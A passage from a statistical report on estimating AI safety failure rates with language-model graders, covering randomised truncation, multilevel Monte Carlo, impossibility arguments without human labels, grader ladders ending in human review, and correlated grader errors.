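(Σ E[Δ_i²]/p_i) · (Σ p_i·c_i) ≥ (Σ √(E[Δ_i²]·c_i))².

If the sum on the right is infinite, at least one of the sums on the left is too. If it is finite, choosing p_i in proportion to √(E[Δ_i²]/c_i) gives equality and the best available trade-off.

Li and Liu ran into the limit when they tried to get unbiased estimates for a type of equation that describes heat flow, groundwater and the deformation of materials, with random coefficients to represent an uneven material. The standard numerical method divides the region into small triangles and approximates the solution with a flat piece on each. Halving the triangles' edges cuts the mean squared change between successive approximations to a quarter, but it also multiplies the number of unknowns by four in two dimensions and by eight in three.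 The estimator therefore has either infinite variance or infinite expected computing time. Shrinking the triangles faster from level to level would make the variance finite but increase the computing time. Li and Liu instead replaced the flat pieces with quadratic ones, which are more accurate on the same mesh if the random coefficients are smooth enough.

### A worked case

We start with the automated grader's bias of 1.88 percentage points and assume, purely for the arithmetic, that each level halves it. The k-th approximation is then 1% + 1.88%·2^(−k), which gives 1.94%, 1.47%, 1.235% and so on towards 1%. We treat these values as fixed, with no noise. Computing Δ_1 takes one unit of work, and the work doubles at each further level.

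From the second level on, Δ_i is −1.88%·2^(−i), so its square falls to a quarter with each level and β is 2. Any ξ between 1 and 2 works. The formula above gives ξ = 1.5 as the best rate, which makes each level about 35% as likely as the one before.

| Level drawn (R) | Probability | Cost of Δ_R | Δ_R, in points | Single-term estimate | Sum estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 1 | +1.94 | 3.00% | 1.94% |
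| 2 | 22.9% | 2 | −0.47 | −2.06% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 4 | −0.235 | −2.91% | −1.27% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 8 | −0.118 | −4.11% | −3.93% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 16 | −0.059 | −5.82% | −7.69% |

No single draw is close to 1%, and about a third of the single-term estimates are negative. The average over all levels is still exactly 1%. Both sums converge, because from the third term onwards each term is about 0.71 times the one before:

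Σ Δ_i²/p_i = 5.82 + 0.97 + 0.68 + 0.48 + … = 9.12

Σ p_i·c_i = 0.65 + 0.46 + 0.32 + 0.23 + … = 2.21

One single-term draw has a variance of 9.12 − 1 = 8.12 squared percentage points and a standard deviation of 2.85 points. Averaging 10,000 draws reduces the standard error to about 0.03 points and is expected to take roughly 22,000 units of computation. A sum draw has a smaller standard deviation, 2.35 points, but takes 3.4 units on average because the computer must also calculate all the lower levels. The two estimators are about equally efficient here.

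About one single-term draw in 18,000 lands on level 10, uses 512 units and returns an estimate of −32.9%. A batch of a few hundred draws will usually contain no draw this extreme, and its observed scatter will then understate the true standard error.

In this noise-free case, randomisation is also inefficient. Computing Y_6 once takes about 32 units and leaves a bias of 0.03 points, while randomisation took 22,000 units to reach a standard error of the same size. *A general method for debiasing a Monte Carlo estimator* (McLeish, 2010) analyses sequences of this form, a limit plus an error that shrinks by a constant factor, and finds that removing the bias raises the mean squared error for the same expected number of steps. Randomisation becomes competitive when the approximations are noisy, because the investigator then has to average many runs anyway.

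Noise in the approximations can, however, leave no suitable choice of p_i. Suppose each Y_k were a 0/1 verdict on one randomly drawn item, with the same averages as before. Then Δ_i² would be 1 whenever two successive verdicts differed. For the averages to differ by 1.88%·2^(−i), the verdicts must differ at least that often, so E[Δ_i²] could at best halve from level to level while the cost doubled. Every term of Σ √(E[Δ_i²]·c_i) would then be at least a fixed positive amount, and no choice of p_i would make both the variance and the expected cost finite. With 0/1 verdicts, the bias must fall by more than half each time the cost doubles for both to be finite.

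### From Russian roulette to option prices

*Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (Beatson and Adams, 2019) traces the idea to unpublished work by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Forsythe and Leibler credited them in 1950 with a way to invert matrices by random sampling, and Kahn credited them in 1955 with a method for following diffusing particles. Von Neumann and Ulam called the sum estimator "Russian roulette". After each term, the program decides at random whether to stop. If it continues, it scales up all later terms to compensate for the runs that stopped. Physicists used the technique for neutron transport. In 1990 Arvo and Kirk introduced it to ray tracing, the simulation of light paths in computer graphics, and rendering software still uses it widely.

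Researchers in other fields kept rediscovering the idea. Atchadé and Jacob (2024), in *Unbiased Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, trace the single-term argument to a 1983 report by Glynn and a 1990 paper by Rychlik. McLeish presented the sum estimator as a general recipe. People often objected that numerical methods such as root-finding and numerical integration, unlike random sampling, gave no easy estimate of their error. McLeish showed that randomising almost any convergent sequence of this kind can give both an unbiased answer and a standard error. The stopping rule can depend on the results so far, so that the program continues for longer while the sequence is still changing, provided that it divides by the correct conditional probabilities.

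*A New Approach to Unbiased Estimation for SDE's* (Rhee and Glynn, 2012) announced another version at about the same time and linked it to a class of problems with a known rate of convergence. *Unbiased Estimation with Square Root Convergence for SDE Models* (Rhee and Glynn, 2015) gives the full account and derives the best probabilities for the random level. "Square root convergence" means that the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the computing time, the same rate as for an ordinary average of unbiased measurements.

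### Stochastic differential equations

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity that drifts and is continually jolted by random shocks. For a price X it reads

dX = μ(X)dt + σ(X)dB,

where μ sets the drift, σ sets the size of the shocks, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path. The target is usually the average of some payoff f(X) at a final date. Except for special choices of μ and σ, a computer can't draw the final price exactly. It divides the period into equal steps and moves the price forward one step at a time. Doubling the number of steps at each level doubles the cost, as in the worked case.

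To compute Δ_i, the program runs the simulation twice with the same Brownian path, once on a fine grid and once on a grid with half as many time steps. The two final prices then differ only because of the grids. With independent paths, they would also differ because the price itself is random, and E[Δ_i²] would not shrink toward zero as the grids got finer.

Theory gives the rate at which the squared change shrinks. Giles's *Multilevel Monte Carlo* distinguishes two kinds of error for a step of length h. The weak error is the bias of the average payoff. The strong error is the typical distance between the simulated path and the exact path driven by the same shocks. In the Euler scheme, the simplest, the weak error is proportional to h but the strong error only to √h. Halving the step therefore halves the squared change and doubles the computation, so no value of ξ works. The Milstein scheme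 adds a correction to each step that makes the strong error proportional to h as well. For payoffs that don't magnify small differences in price, the squared change then falls to a quarter per level, and any ξ between 1 and 2 works. This is why Rhee and Glynn's 2012 condition requires a strong error of order greater than 1/2.

McLeish tested the sum estimator on the Heston model, in which the size of the shocks varies at random. In one setting, a million simulations gave an option price of 34.985 with a standard error of 0.011. The known value is 35.000, which is 1.4 standard errors away, so the two agree well. In a second setting, the same number of simulations gave 6.812 with a standard error of 0.005. The known value is 6.801, and the gap of about 2.1 standard errors is on the edge of what chance would explain.

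### Multilevel Monte Carlo keeps a small bias

Most practitioners use the same series of changes without random stopping. Multilevel Monte Carlo, which Stefan Heinrich and Mike Giles pioneered in the 2000s, fixes a top level L in advance. It runs n_i independent simulations of the change at each level i, averages them, and adds up the averages. The sum has expectation E[Y_L], so the bias of level L remains. The investigator picks L high enough to make that bias tolerable.

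The gain over ordinary simulation is large. To reach an error of ε by simulating everything on one fine grid, the investigator needs a number of paths proportional to ε^(−2), each with a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, for a total cost proportional to ε^(−3). Multilevel Monte Carlo runs most of its simulations on coarse grids and only a few on fine ones. If V_i is the variance of the change at level i and C_i its cost, Giles shows that the best n_i is proportional to √(V_i/C_i), and that the cost of reaching a variance of ε² is

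ε^(−2) · (Σ √(V_i·C_i))².

This is nearly the sum that determines whether randomised truncation can have both finite variance and finite expected cost, but with variances in place of average squares. When it stays bounded as L grows, multilevel Monte Carlo has a cost proportional to ε^(−2) despite its bias. Vihola points out that randomised truncation has finite variance and finite expected cost under essentially the same conditions.

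The methods behave differently when the conditions fail. A multilevel estimate has finitely many levels, so its computing time is always finite, but it grows faster as ε shrinks. If the variance of the changes shrinks exactly as fast as the time to compute them grows, the total time gains an extra factor of (log ε)². If the variance shrinks more slowly, the total time grows as a higher power of 1/ε. Randomised truncation must give up either finite variance or finite expected computing time. Rhee and Glynn suggest keeping the variance finite and accepting an infinite expected time, and they show that the time needed to reach a given accuracy can still be close to that of the multilevel method.

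### What unbiasedness costs

An average of n single-term draws is a multilevel estimate in which the number of simulations at each level i is random, with mean n·p_i. This randomness adds noise. In the worked case, the approximations are fixed numbers, so all the noise comes from drawing some levels more often than expected and others less often.

Vihola uses stratification to remove most of the extra variance that comes from drawing the n levels independently. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal parts, draws one random number in each, and converts these numbers into levels. A level with p_i = 0.229 then comes up in almost exactly 22.9% of the draws. The estimate remains unbiased. As n grows, its variance multiplied by n approaches Σ var(Δ_i)/p_i, the value for a multilevel estimate with the same allocation, and the expected computation per draw also converges to the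 multilevel value. In large runs, an unbiased estimate therefore needs almost no more computation than an equally accurate multilevel estimate, as long as the p_i can be chosen to keep both the variance and the expected computation finite.

Experiments on four SDE models support this. Vihola compared the methods at n = 1,000,000 by multiplying computation by mean squared error, so a lower product means less computation for the same accuracy. By this measure, independent single-term draws needed 2% to 10% more computation than multilevel Monte Carlo in three standard models, and stratified draws needed at most 2% more. In the fourth model, which Vihola designed to have large biases at the coarse levels, independent draws needed about fifteen times as much computation as the multilevel method, while stratified draws needed slightly less. The multilevel method in these tests used a fixed allocation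 tuned in advance, whereas practical versions often choose the number of levels and simulations as they run.

Randomised truncation may take more computation, but it gives the investigator independent, unbiased draws, which make a confidence interval simple to calculate. More draws always improve the answer, and the investigator doesn't have to decide whether to raise the top level. Many processors can also work separately and pool their results, because there is no shared bias that would remain after averaging.

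*When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2024) analyses the parallel advantage mathematically. Unbiased estimators don't automatically reduce total computation. When the variance and expected computation per draw can both be kept finite, biased and unbiased methods both need total computation proportional to ε^(−2). Unbiased estimators save waiting time, because with enough processors each makes one draw and the user waits only for the slowest. That wait depends on how often a draw needs a very large amount of computation. If computation doubles with each successive approximation and ξ = 1.5, the paper's bound on the expected wait grows roughly as ε^(−4/3).

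The same analysis covers a multilevel method rearranged so that every processor gets an equal share of the work. It finishes sooner than randomised truncation but uses more computation in total. A randomised version that cuts off the longest runs can match its speed without the extra computation, but it introduces a small, controlled bias.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a user can accidentally reintroduce bias by abandoning draws that take too long. In the worked case, a user who gave up on every single-term draw beyond level 5 and recorded it as zero would get an average of 1.059% instead of 1%. That average equals Y_5, so the random draws would have no advantage over stopping at level 5.

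## When the grader's bias does not vanish with refinement

Randomised truncation works for price simulations because the simulated average converges to the true one as the time grid gets finer, which mathematicians have proved. Nobody has proved anything similar for language-model graders. If a developer replaces a small grader with a large one, and then lets the large one reason for longer, the reported rates may approach the human rate quickly, approach it very slowly, or settle on a different number.

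### Three ways the bias can behave

The table shows three imaginary series of graders. Each starts with the cheap grader from the running example, which gives a rate of 2.88% when the true rate is 1%. k is the number of refinements since that first grader.

| Refinements (k) | 1% + 1.88%·2^(−k) | 1% + 1.88%/(k+1) | 1.3% + 1.58%·2^(−k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88% | 2.88% | 2.88% |
| 1 | 1.94% | 1.94% | 2.09% |
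| 2 | 1.47% | 1.63% | 1.70% |
| 5 | 1.06% | 1.31% | 1.35% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.17% | 1.30% |
| 20 | 1.00% | 1.09% | 1.30% |
| Limit | 1% | 1% | 1.3% |

If the bias vanishes at a known rate, the developer needs no human labels. If they know that each refinement halves the bias, they can double the second rate and subtract the first: 2 × 1.94% − 2.88% = 1%. An upper bound on the bias is also useful. Vihola quotes a theorem by Giles in which the bias at level k is at most c·2^(−αk) for some constants c and α. A developer who knew that c was 1.88 points and α was 1 could stop at level 8, where the bias is below 0.01 points. They could also choose probabilities for randomised truncation that keep the variance and the expected amount of computation finite.

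If the bias vanishes at an unknown rate, randomised truncation is still unbiased in theory but can be useless in practice. Suppose the bias shrinks as 1/(k+1) while the work doubles with each refinement. Then no choice of probabilities makes both the variance and the expected work finite. A developer who wrongly assumes that the bias halves each time, and chooses probabilities to suit, gets an estimator with infinite variance and no warning. About three in four batches of 10,000 draws never go past level 10. The estimates from those batches average 1.17% and vary by only about 0.04 percentage points, so the developer would report a narrow interval that misses the true rate.

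The bias can also level off above zero, as in the last column. The graders still converge, but on 1.3%.

A developer can't distinguish a bias that levels off from one that vanishes slowly by looking at grader scores. The two columns in the table do separate by level 20, but slower declines exist. Take the series

1% + 0.3%·L/(L + k) + 1.58%·2^(−k)

with L equal to one million. It eventually falls to 1%. At level 20 it differs from the series that levels off by 0.000006 percentage points, while the standard error of a rate measured on 100,000 outputs is about 0.036 points. A developer who can afford more levels or more outputs would separate these two series, but a larger L produces another pair that they can't separate. The same is true at any finite budget.

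### Randomised truncation finds the graders' own limit

Suppose the developer runs randomised truncation on the graders that level off, with the probabilities from the earlier worked case. The change at level 1 is +2.09 points. The change at each later level i is −1.58·2^(−i) points, and these later changes add up to −0.79 points. The single-term estimator therefore averages 2.09 − 0.79 = 1.30 points, so it is exactly unbiased for 1.3%, but the true failure rate is 1%.

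The variance and the expected computation are both finite, so neither reveals the error. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.027 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 1.25% to 1.35%. With a million draws, the interval narrows to 1.295%–1.305%. Doubling the second rate and subtracting the first gives the same wrong answer, 2 × 2.09% − 2.88% = 1.30%. Both methods find the limit of the series correctly, but only a comparison with human labels could show that this limit differs from the true failure rate.

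### Why no estimator can work from grader scores alone

A cleverer formula can't solve this problem. The argument compares two possible worlds that contain the same 100,000 outputs. People would call 1,000 of them failures in world A and 1,300 in world B. The other 300 might be replies explaining how to pick a lock, which the human procedure allows in A and forbids in B. The argument has three premises:

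1. The estimator uses only the outputs, the graders' scores and random numbers. It may run as many graders as it likes, at any cost.
2. Every grader scores every output the same way in both worlds. This is possible because a grader reads the output and its own prompt, and has no access to verdicts that people have not yet given.
3. Nothing the developer knows rules out either world.

The first two premises imply that the estimator has the same distribution in A and B, and therefore the same average. The failure rate is 1% in A and 1.3% in B, so the estimator's bias is at least 0.15 percentage points in at least one of the two worlds. More computation makes the estimate more precise but doesn't move its average closer to the true failure rate.

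Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Putting human-labelled examples in the grader's prompt breaks the second premise, but only by adding human labels to the calculation. A developer might also find world A implausible and trust the graders. That is a reasonable bet in some settings, but it rejects the third premise by assuming something about people that the scores don't support. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reaches the same practical conclusion, that estimating and correcting a grader's error requires human-labelled data.

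Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, prove related limits on ranking models without human labels, which hold even with unlimited data. They say no averaging or ensemble method can overcome these limits. In this report's setting, if the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, a reported rate of 2.88% fits both a failure rate of 1% with a false positive rate of 2% and a failure rate of 1.3% with a false positive rate of 1.73%.

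Model rankings are sometimes easier to recover than failure rates. With pass/fail verdicts, one grader is enough to rank models correctly if it does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. With three or more score levels, even constant error rates don't guarantee that the true ranking can be recovered. Assuming constant error rates is also a strong assumption, since the HarmBench classifier was about twice as likely to flag a harmful reply from Llama-2 as one from Llama-3.

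### A finite ladder that ends with people

The repair is to stop treating the human verdict as the limit of a series and make it the last step. Let G₀ be the cheap grader's verdict and G₁ the dearer grader's. Then

E[H] = E[G₀] + E[G₁ − G₀] + E[H − G₁].

G₀ and G₁ cancel, so this is true whatever the graders do. To estimate the right-hand side, the developer runs the cheap grader on everything, sends each output to the dearer grader with probability π₁, and sends it to people with probability π₂. Writing ξ₁ and ξ₂ for the two coin tosses, each output gets the value

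Z = G₀ + (G₁ − G₀)·ξ₁/π₁ + (H − G₁)·ξ₂/π₂.

The dearer grader must also score every output that people label, because the last term needs both verdicts. The averages of ξ₁ and ξ₂ are π₁ and π₂, so for any given output

E[Z] = G₀ + (G₁ − G₀) + (H − G₁) = H.

The proof requires both probabilities to be known and above zero, but it doesn't require G₁ to be closer to H than G₀ is. If G₁ were worse than G₀, the estimate would be noisier but still unbiased. Because there are only three terms, the conditions for swapping an average with an infinite sum no longer matter.

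*Unbiased Bayes for Big Data* (Strathmann, Sejdinovic and Girolami, 2015) uses a ladder of this kind in statistics to estimate an average that takes a lot of computation on a full dataset. The first level computes the average from a small batch, each later level doubles the batch size, and the last level uses all the data. Because the last level is the exact target, the conditions for unbiased truncation hold automatically, and the variance is finite for any given dataset. The estimate is unbiased however quickly the smaller batches approach the full answer, but they must approach it fast enough to stop the variance from growing as the dataset grows.

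The cheap grader flags the reply about disposing of old medicines because of its topic. Suppose the more expensive grader passes it, as a human does. With π₁ = 0.2, Z is 1 with probability 0.8 and 1 + (0 − 1) × 5 = −4 with probability 0.2. Its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0, which equals the human label, so the middle step corrects the false flag. The last term is zero whether or not a person sees the reply, because the more expensive grader agrees with the human. Without the middle step, the correction would have to come from human labels, and Z would occasionally be −49.

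### The standard error of the ladder

Suppose the developer sends 20% of the 100,000 outputs to the dearer grader and, by a separate toss, 2% to people. Because the tosses are independent, their contributions to the variance add up:

Var(θ̂) = (1/N) [ Var(H) + E[(G₁ − G₀)²]·(1/π₁ − 1) + E[(H − G₁)²]·(1/π₂ − 1) ].

The second term depends on how often the two graders disagree. Assume that their errors are independent once H is given. They then disagree on 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14% of failures and on 0.02 × 0.995 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 2.48% of other outputs, or 2.6% overall. The dearer grader disagrees with people on 0.545% of outputs. The bracket becomes

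0.0099 + 0.02595 × 4 + 0.00545 × 49 = 0.0099 + 0.1038 + 0.2671 = 0.3808.

Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.32 when people correct the cheap grader directly.

| Design, each with about 2,000 human labels | Cost | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People only | $10,000 | 0.22 |
| Cheap grader on all outputs | $10,100 | 0.32 |
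| Cheap grader on all, dearer grader on 20% | $11,180 | 0.20 |
| Dearer grader on 20%, no cheap grader | $11,080 | 0.18 |
| Dearer grader on all outputs | $15,000 | 0.17 |

The fourth row shows that adding a step does not always help. Here the cheap grader makes the ladder worse, for the same reason it made the plain correction worse. It disagrees with the more expensive grader on 2.6% of outputs, while the variance of the more expensive grader's verdicts is only 1.4%.

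The standard error also depends on how the developer chooses the outputs that people label. If the developer draws one in ten of the outputs that the more expensive grader has already scored, people still label 2% of all outputs. The errors of the two steps then partly cancel, and the full ladder's standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 points.

The ladder still works when the graders share errors. If the cheap grader also made every error that the more expensive one makes, the two would disagree on only 1.5% of outputs, and the standard error with independent tosses would again be 0.18 points. Agreement between the graders makes the middle step cheaper, but people still have to correct the errors that both make.

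### The price of the bias that refinement leaves

The human step accounts for 70% of the variance in this ladder. Its term, (H − G₁)·ξ₂/π₂, has an average square of E[(H − G₁)²]/π₂, which is 0.00545/0.02 = 0.2725. Nearly all of that is noise from the coin toss. A better top grader shrinks the numerator, but if better graders stop getting closer to the human labels, the developer can reduce the noise only by paying for more of those labels.

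Even if refining the graders that level off at 1.3% cost nothing, the best of them would still disagree with people on at least 0.3% of outputs, because the share of disagreements between 0/1 verdicts can't be smaller than the bias. With 2,000 human labels, the bracket in the variance formula is then at least 0.0099 + 0.003 × 49 = 0.157, and the standard error is at least 0.125 points. If the graders' verdicts converged on the human ones instead, the standard error would fall to 0.03 points, the sampling error that remains when people grade everything.

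Under randomised truncation, the same 0.3 points remained in the answer as a bias the developer could not see. In the ladder, they appear in the standard error, which the developer can estimate from the human labels and report.

If the last step of the ladder is a larger model, which Angelopoulos and colleagues allow, the estimate is unbiased only for that model's verdict. In the running example, if the more expensive grader were the last step, the estimate would average 1.445%.

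*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment of this type, which estimates how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists are consistent with known facts. The reference verdict is the majority of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a smaller model supplies the cheap scores. The paper cites earlier work in which such majority verdicts agreed with people more than 95% of the time. That supports using them as the reference when comparing estimators, but 95% agreement still allows a bias of up to five percentage points.

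### Several graders under one budget

A developer with several graders has to divide the budget among them. As in multilevel simulation, the probability of each step in a ladder with independent tosses should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of its average squared change to its cost. In the running example, the average squared change is 0.02595 for the step between graders (their disagreement rate), at $0.05 per score, and 0.00545 for the human step, at $5.05. The ratio of the two probabilities should therefore be about 22 to 1, so if people label 2% of the outputs, the more expensive grader should score about 44%. The standard error is then 0.18 points for $12,356, compared with 0.20 if the same money is spent only on human labels.

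Cowen-Breen and colleagues solve a more general version of the problem, in which the evaluator can score some outputs with one grader, others with two, and others with everything. They choose the number of outputs for each combination, and the weight of each score, to minimise the variance within the budget. A ladder with a weight on each grader is one such design, which they call a "PPI++ cascade". If the evaluator knows how strongly the scores vary and correlate, no estimator within the budget, biased or unbiased, has a lower worst-case squared error than theirs. In practice the evaluator has to estimate these correlations. Errors in them make the design less efficient but don't bias the failure-rate estimate, as long as the correlations are estimated from separate data.

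In three settings, each with 250 labelled items, the method had a smaller error than every alternative at every budget. It used cheap graders at small budgets and better ones as the budget grew. When the task was to detect mistakes in mathematical solutions, it moved towards a ladder. The experiments used the same labels for planning and for the estimate, which introduces a small bias. In the biography experiment, the 95% intervals covered the target about 94% of the time at large budgets.

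*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that goes further, choosing for each case which graders to run and how likely a human check should be. It was developed for monitoring medical AI, where the trusted label is a clinician's review of the patient's chart. On simulated data and three healthcare tasks, its intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than with a single grader at the budgets where the choice of grader mattered. At other budgets, it matched the better of the single graders. The design keeps the condition that makes the ladder unbiased, that every case's chance of human review is at least some fixed positive minimum.

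Without a human step, the same kind of optimisation can choose a bad grader. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every grader's scores for an output average to that output's true score, and that graders differ only in noise and price. The best plan is then to give each output to the grader with the lowest product of cost and variance. The paper describes the assumption as an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration. If the assumption fails, the plan can favour a cheap grader that makes the same mistake on every run, because its scores hardly vary.

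### Do better or more numerous graders converge on human verdicts?

If graders made independent errors, the majority vote of a large panel would come close to the human verdict, and the developer would need few human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

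On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was φ = 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) for k models. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/φ, about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94% of pairs, after allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

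All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), where Kohli expected fewer than one if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. The shared mistakes also leaned toward "contradiction", which made up 51% of the errors on pairs that all nine models got wrong, although only 16.5% of all pairs had that human label. Errors that lean the same way bias the estimated rate, and averaging more models doesn't remove them.

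Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models. Their target was the mix of labels that 100 people gave each item, rather than the majority label. They measured how close the panel's mix came to that target, then asked how many randomly chosen people would come equally close.

| Task | 32 models are worth | Projected ceiling for an unlimited panel |
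|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs from mixed sources (MNLI) | 2.30 people | 2.39 |
| Sentence pairs from image captions (SNLI) | 3.75 people | 3.99 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (αNLI) | 3.45 people | 3.66 |

The panel's error falls as models are added, then levels off above zero. This projection assumes that further models would resemble the present ones, so a very different kind of grader could have a lower error. In a separate check on a task closer to safety grading, another panel of 32 models judged whether 1,000 online comments were toxic and was equivalent to 1.49 people.

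These figures exaggerate the problem for a developer who wants only an overall rate, because a panel's mistakes on individual items can cancel when they go in opposite directions. Li and colleagues split the squared error into a constant part, which is the same across all items and would bias an overall rate, and a part that varies from item to item. The constant part was 11.3% of the error on the first task, 4.8% on the second and 0.1% on the third. The sentence tasks also contain many items on which people disagree, so a failure definition with clearer boundaries might produce fewer shared errors.

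*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models still make fewer errors in total, so a grader's bias could fall with refinement. But the finding suggests that a second model is unlikely to catch the errors that remain.

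In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for a different type of grader whose errors are independent of those made by language models. Their two "decision models", Jev and Decider, return probabilities over fixed answers and write no reasoning. They compared these with ordinary language-model graders on human-labelled material, including essays, dialogues and medical chatbot replies. They then took each decision model's most confident errors on seven sets and checked whether the language models gave the same wrong answer.

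| Decision model | Fast graders repeated its error | Higher-priced graders repeated its error | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 94.8% | 50–52% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 79.8% | 48% |

The more expensive graders repeated somewhat fewer of the errors, but still far more than they would if their errors were independent. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters, so they share a bias as well as noise. Decider was a partial exception, marking lower than the human raters on four sets.

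The cause is uncertain. On material with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The graders also used the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the raters had each benchmark's own instructions, which may have contained conventions missing from the rubrics. A stronger model could not infer those missing conventions, but a better rubric might remove that part of the bias.

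The same experiment shows a risk in sending only uncertain outputs to a second grader. Shared errors were most common among Jev's most confident verdicts, which would never reach the second grader. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, deferring Jev's uncertain verdicts to a fast language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. With higher-priced models as the second grader, the gain over the best single grader of either price level was at most 1.7 points.

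Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested refinement more directly, by stopping one model's reasoning after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words. Its verdicts on mathematical solutions correlated better with the reference labels as it reasoned for longer, but the longer-thinking versions were "not in general less biased". Correlation can improve without bias shrinking, because adding a constant to every score changes the bias but not the correlation. Longer reasoning therefore made the correction less noisy, but the correction was still needed. In another experiment, on which of two chatbot replies people preferred, Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated no better with human choices than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

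The evidence comes from a few tasks and mostly concerns individual verdicts, so it doesn't establish that bias stops shrinking before it reaches zero in every series of safety graders. But refinement repeatedly left errors that many models shared, and a developer has no good reason to assume that the remaining bias is zero.

### Assuming a bound on the mismatch

Some methods replace human labels with an assumption about how far the grader's scores can be from people's. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the best of several options using a cheap evaluator and an expensive one. Earlier work assumes a fixed, known limit on the difference between the two evaluators' averages. *Beyond Static Bias* lets the cheap evaluator improve with use, and assumes a known limit on its accumulated mismatch after any number of queries. Under either assumption, adding the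 limit to the usual sampling error gives a valid interval from the cheap evaluator's scores alone.

In the running example, the more expensive grader gives a failure rate of 1.445% on 100,000 outputs, with a 95% sampling error of ±0.07 percentage points. If the developer knows that the grader's bias is at most 0.5 points, the true rate lies between about 0.87% and 2.02%. This interval costs $5,000 and needs no new human labels. It is wider than the ±0.44-point interval from 2,000 human labels, and grading more outputs cannot narrow it below ±0.5 points.

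The bound works because it removes the third premise of the impossibility argument. If the graders settle at 1.3% and the developer knows that this limit is within 0.1 points of the human rate, the developer can rule out the world with a 1% failure rate. But if the bound is too small, the interval can miss the true rate. If the developer had bounded the more expensive grader's bias at 0.3 points, the interval would have run from 1.07% to 1.82% and excluded the true rate, because the actual bias is 0.445 points. The developer could not have detected the mistake from the grader's scores.

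A bound taken from an earlier evaluation may not carry over to a new model. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead use human labels on the model under test to estimate a range for the grader's sensitivity and another for its false positive rate. Each range should contain the true value with 75% probability. They accept some bias when a range is wrong in exchange for less noise. They report a squared error up to about 9% lower than competing methods, or 30% lower when they fit separate ranges for outputs of differing grader confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but the method still needs some.

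## How many human labels the correction saves

The plain correction counts every flag as a whole failure, but only 900 of the cheap grader's 2,880 flags mark real failures. A developer can instead count each flag as a fraction of a failure. With the right fraction, even the cheap grader saves some human labels, though its correlation with the human verdicts limits how many.

### A weight on the grader's verdicts

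Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the grader's verdicts by a weight λ. When people label n outputs from a pool of N, the estimate is

θ̂ = (average of H over the n outputs) + λ·[(average of G over all N) − (average of G over the n outputs)].

Setting λ = 0 ignores the grader, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The bracket shows whether the labelled sample has, by chance, a higher or lower flag rate than the pool. Suppose the 2,000 labelled outputs include 24 failures (1.2%) and 70 flags (3.5%), while the cheap grader flags 2.88% of the pool. A sample with too many flags probably also has too many failures, so the estimate should come down. Plain PPI subtracts the full surplus of 0.62 percentage points and gives 0.58%, which is far too low. With λ = 0.31, it subtracts 0.19 points and gives 1.01%.

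The estimate is unbiased for any λ that the developer fixes before seeing the labels. λG is simply the score of another grader, and the proof for the plain correction holds for any grader. The weight does change the variance, which for n outputs drawn at random from the pool is

Var(θ̂) = Var(H)/N + (1/n − 1/N)·Var(H − λG).

Only the last factor depends on λ, and it expands to

Var(H − λG) = Var(H) − 2λ·Cov(H, G) + λ²·Var(G).

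This is a parabola in λ. Its minimum is Var(H)(1 − ρ²), reached at λ* = Cov(H, G)/Var(G), where ρ is the correlation between H and G. If the pool and the labelled sample are separate, the best weight is slightly smaller, at λ*/(1 + n/N).

For 0/1 verdicts, λ* is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. With the cheap grader, 31.2% of flagged outputs and 0.1% of unflagged outputs are failures, so λ* is 0.31.

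| | Cheap grader | Dearer grader |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight λ* | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| ρ² | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Standard error, people only (λ = 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
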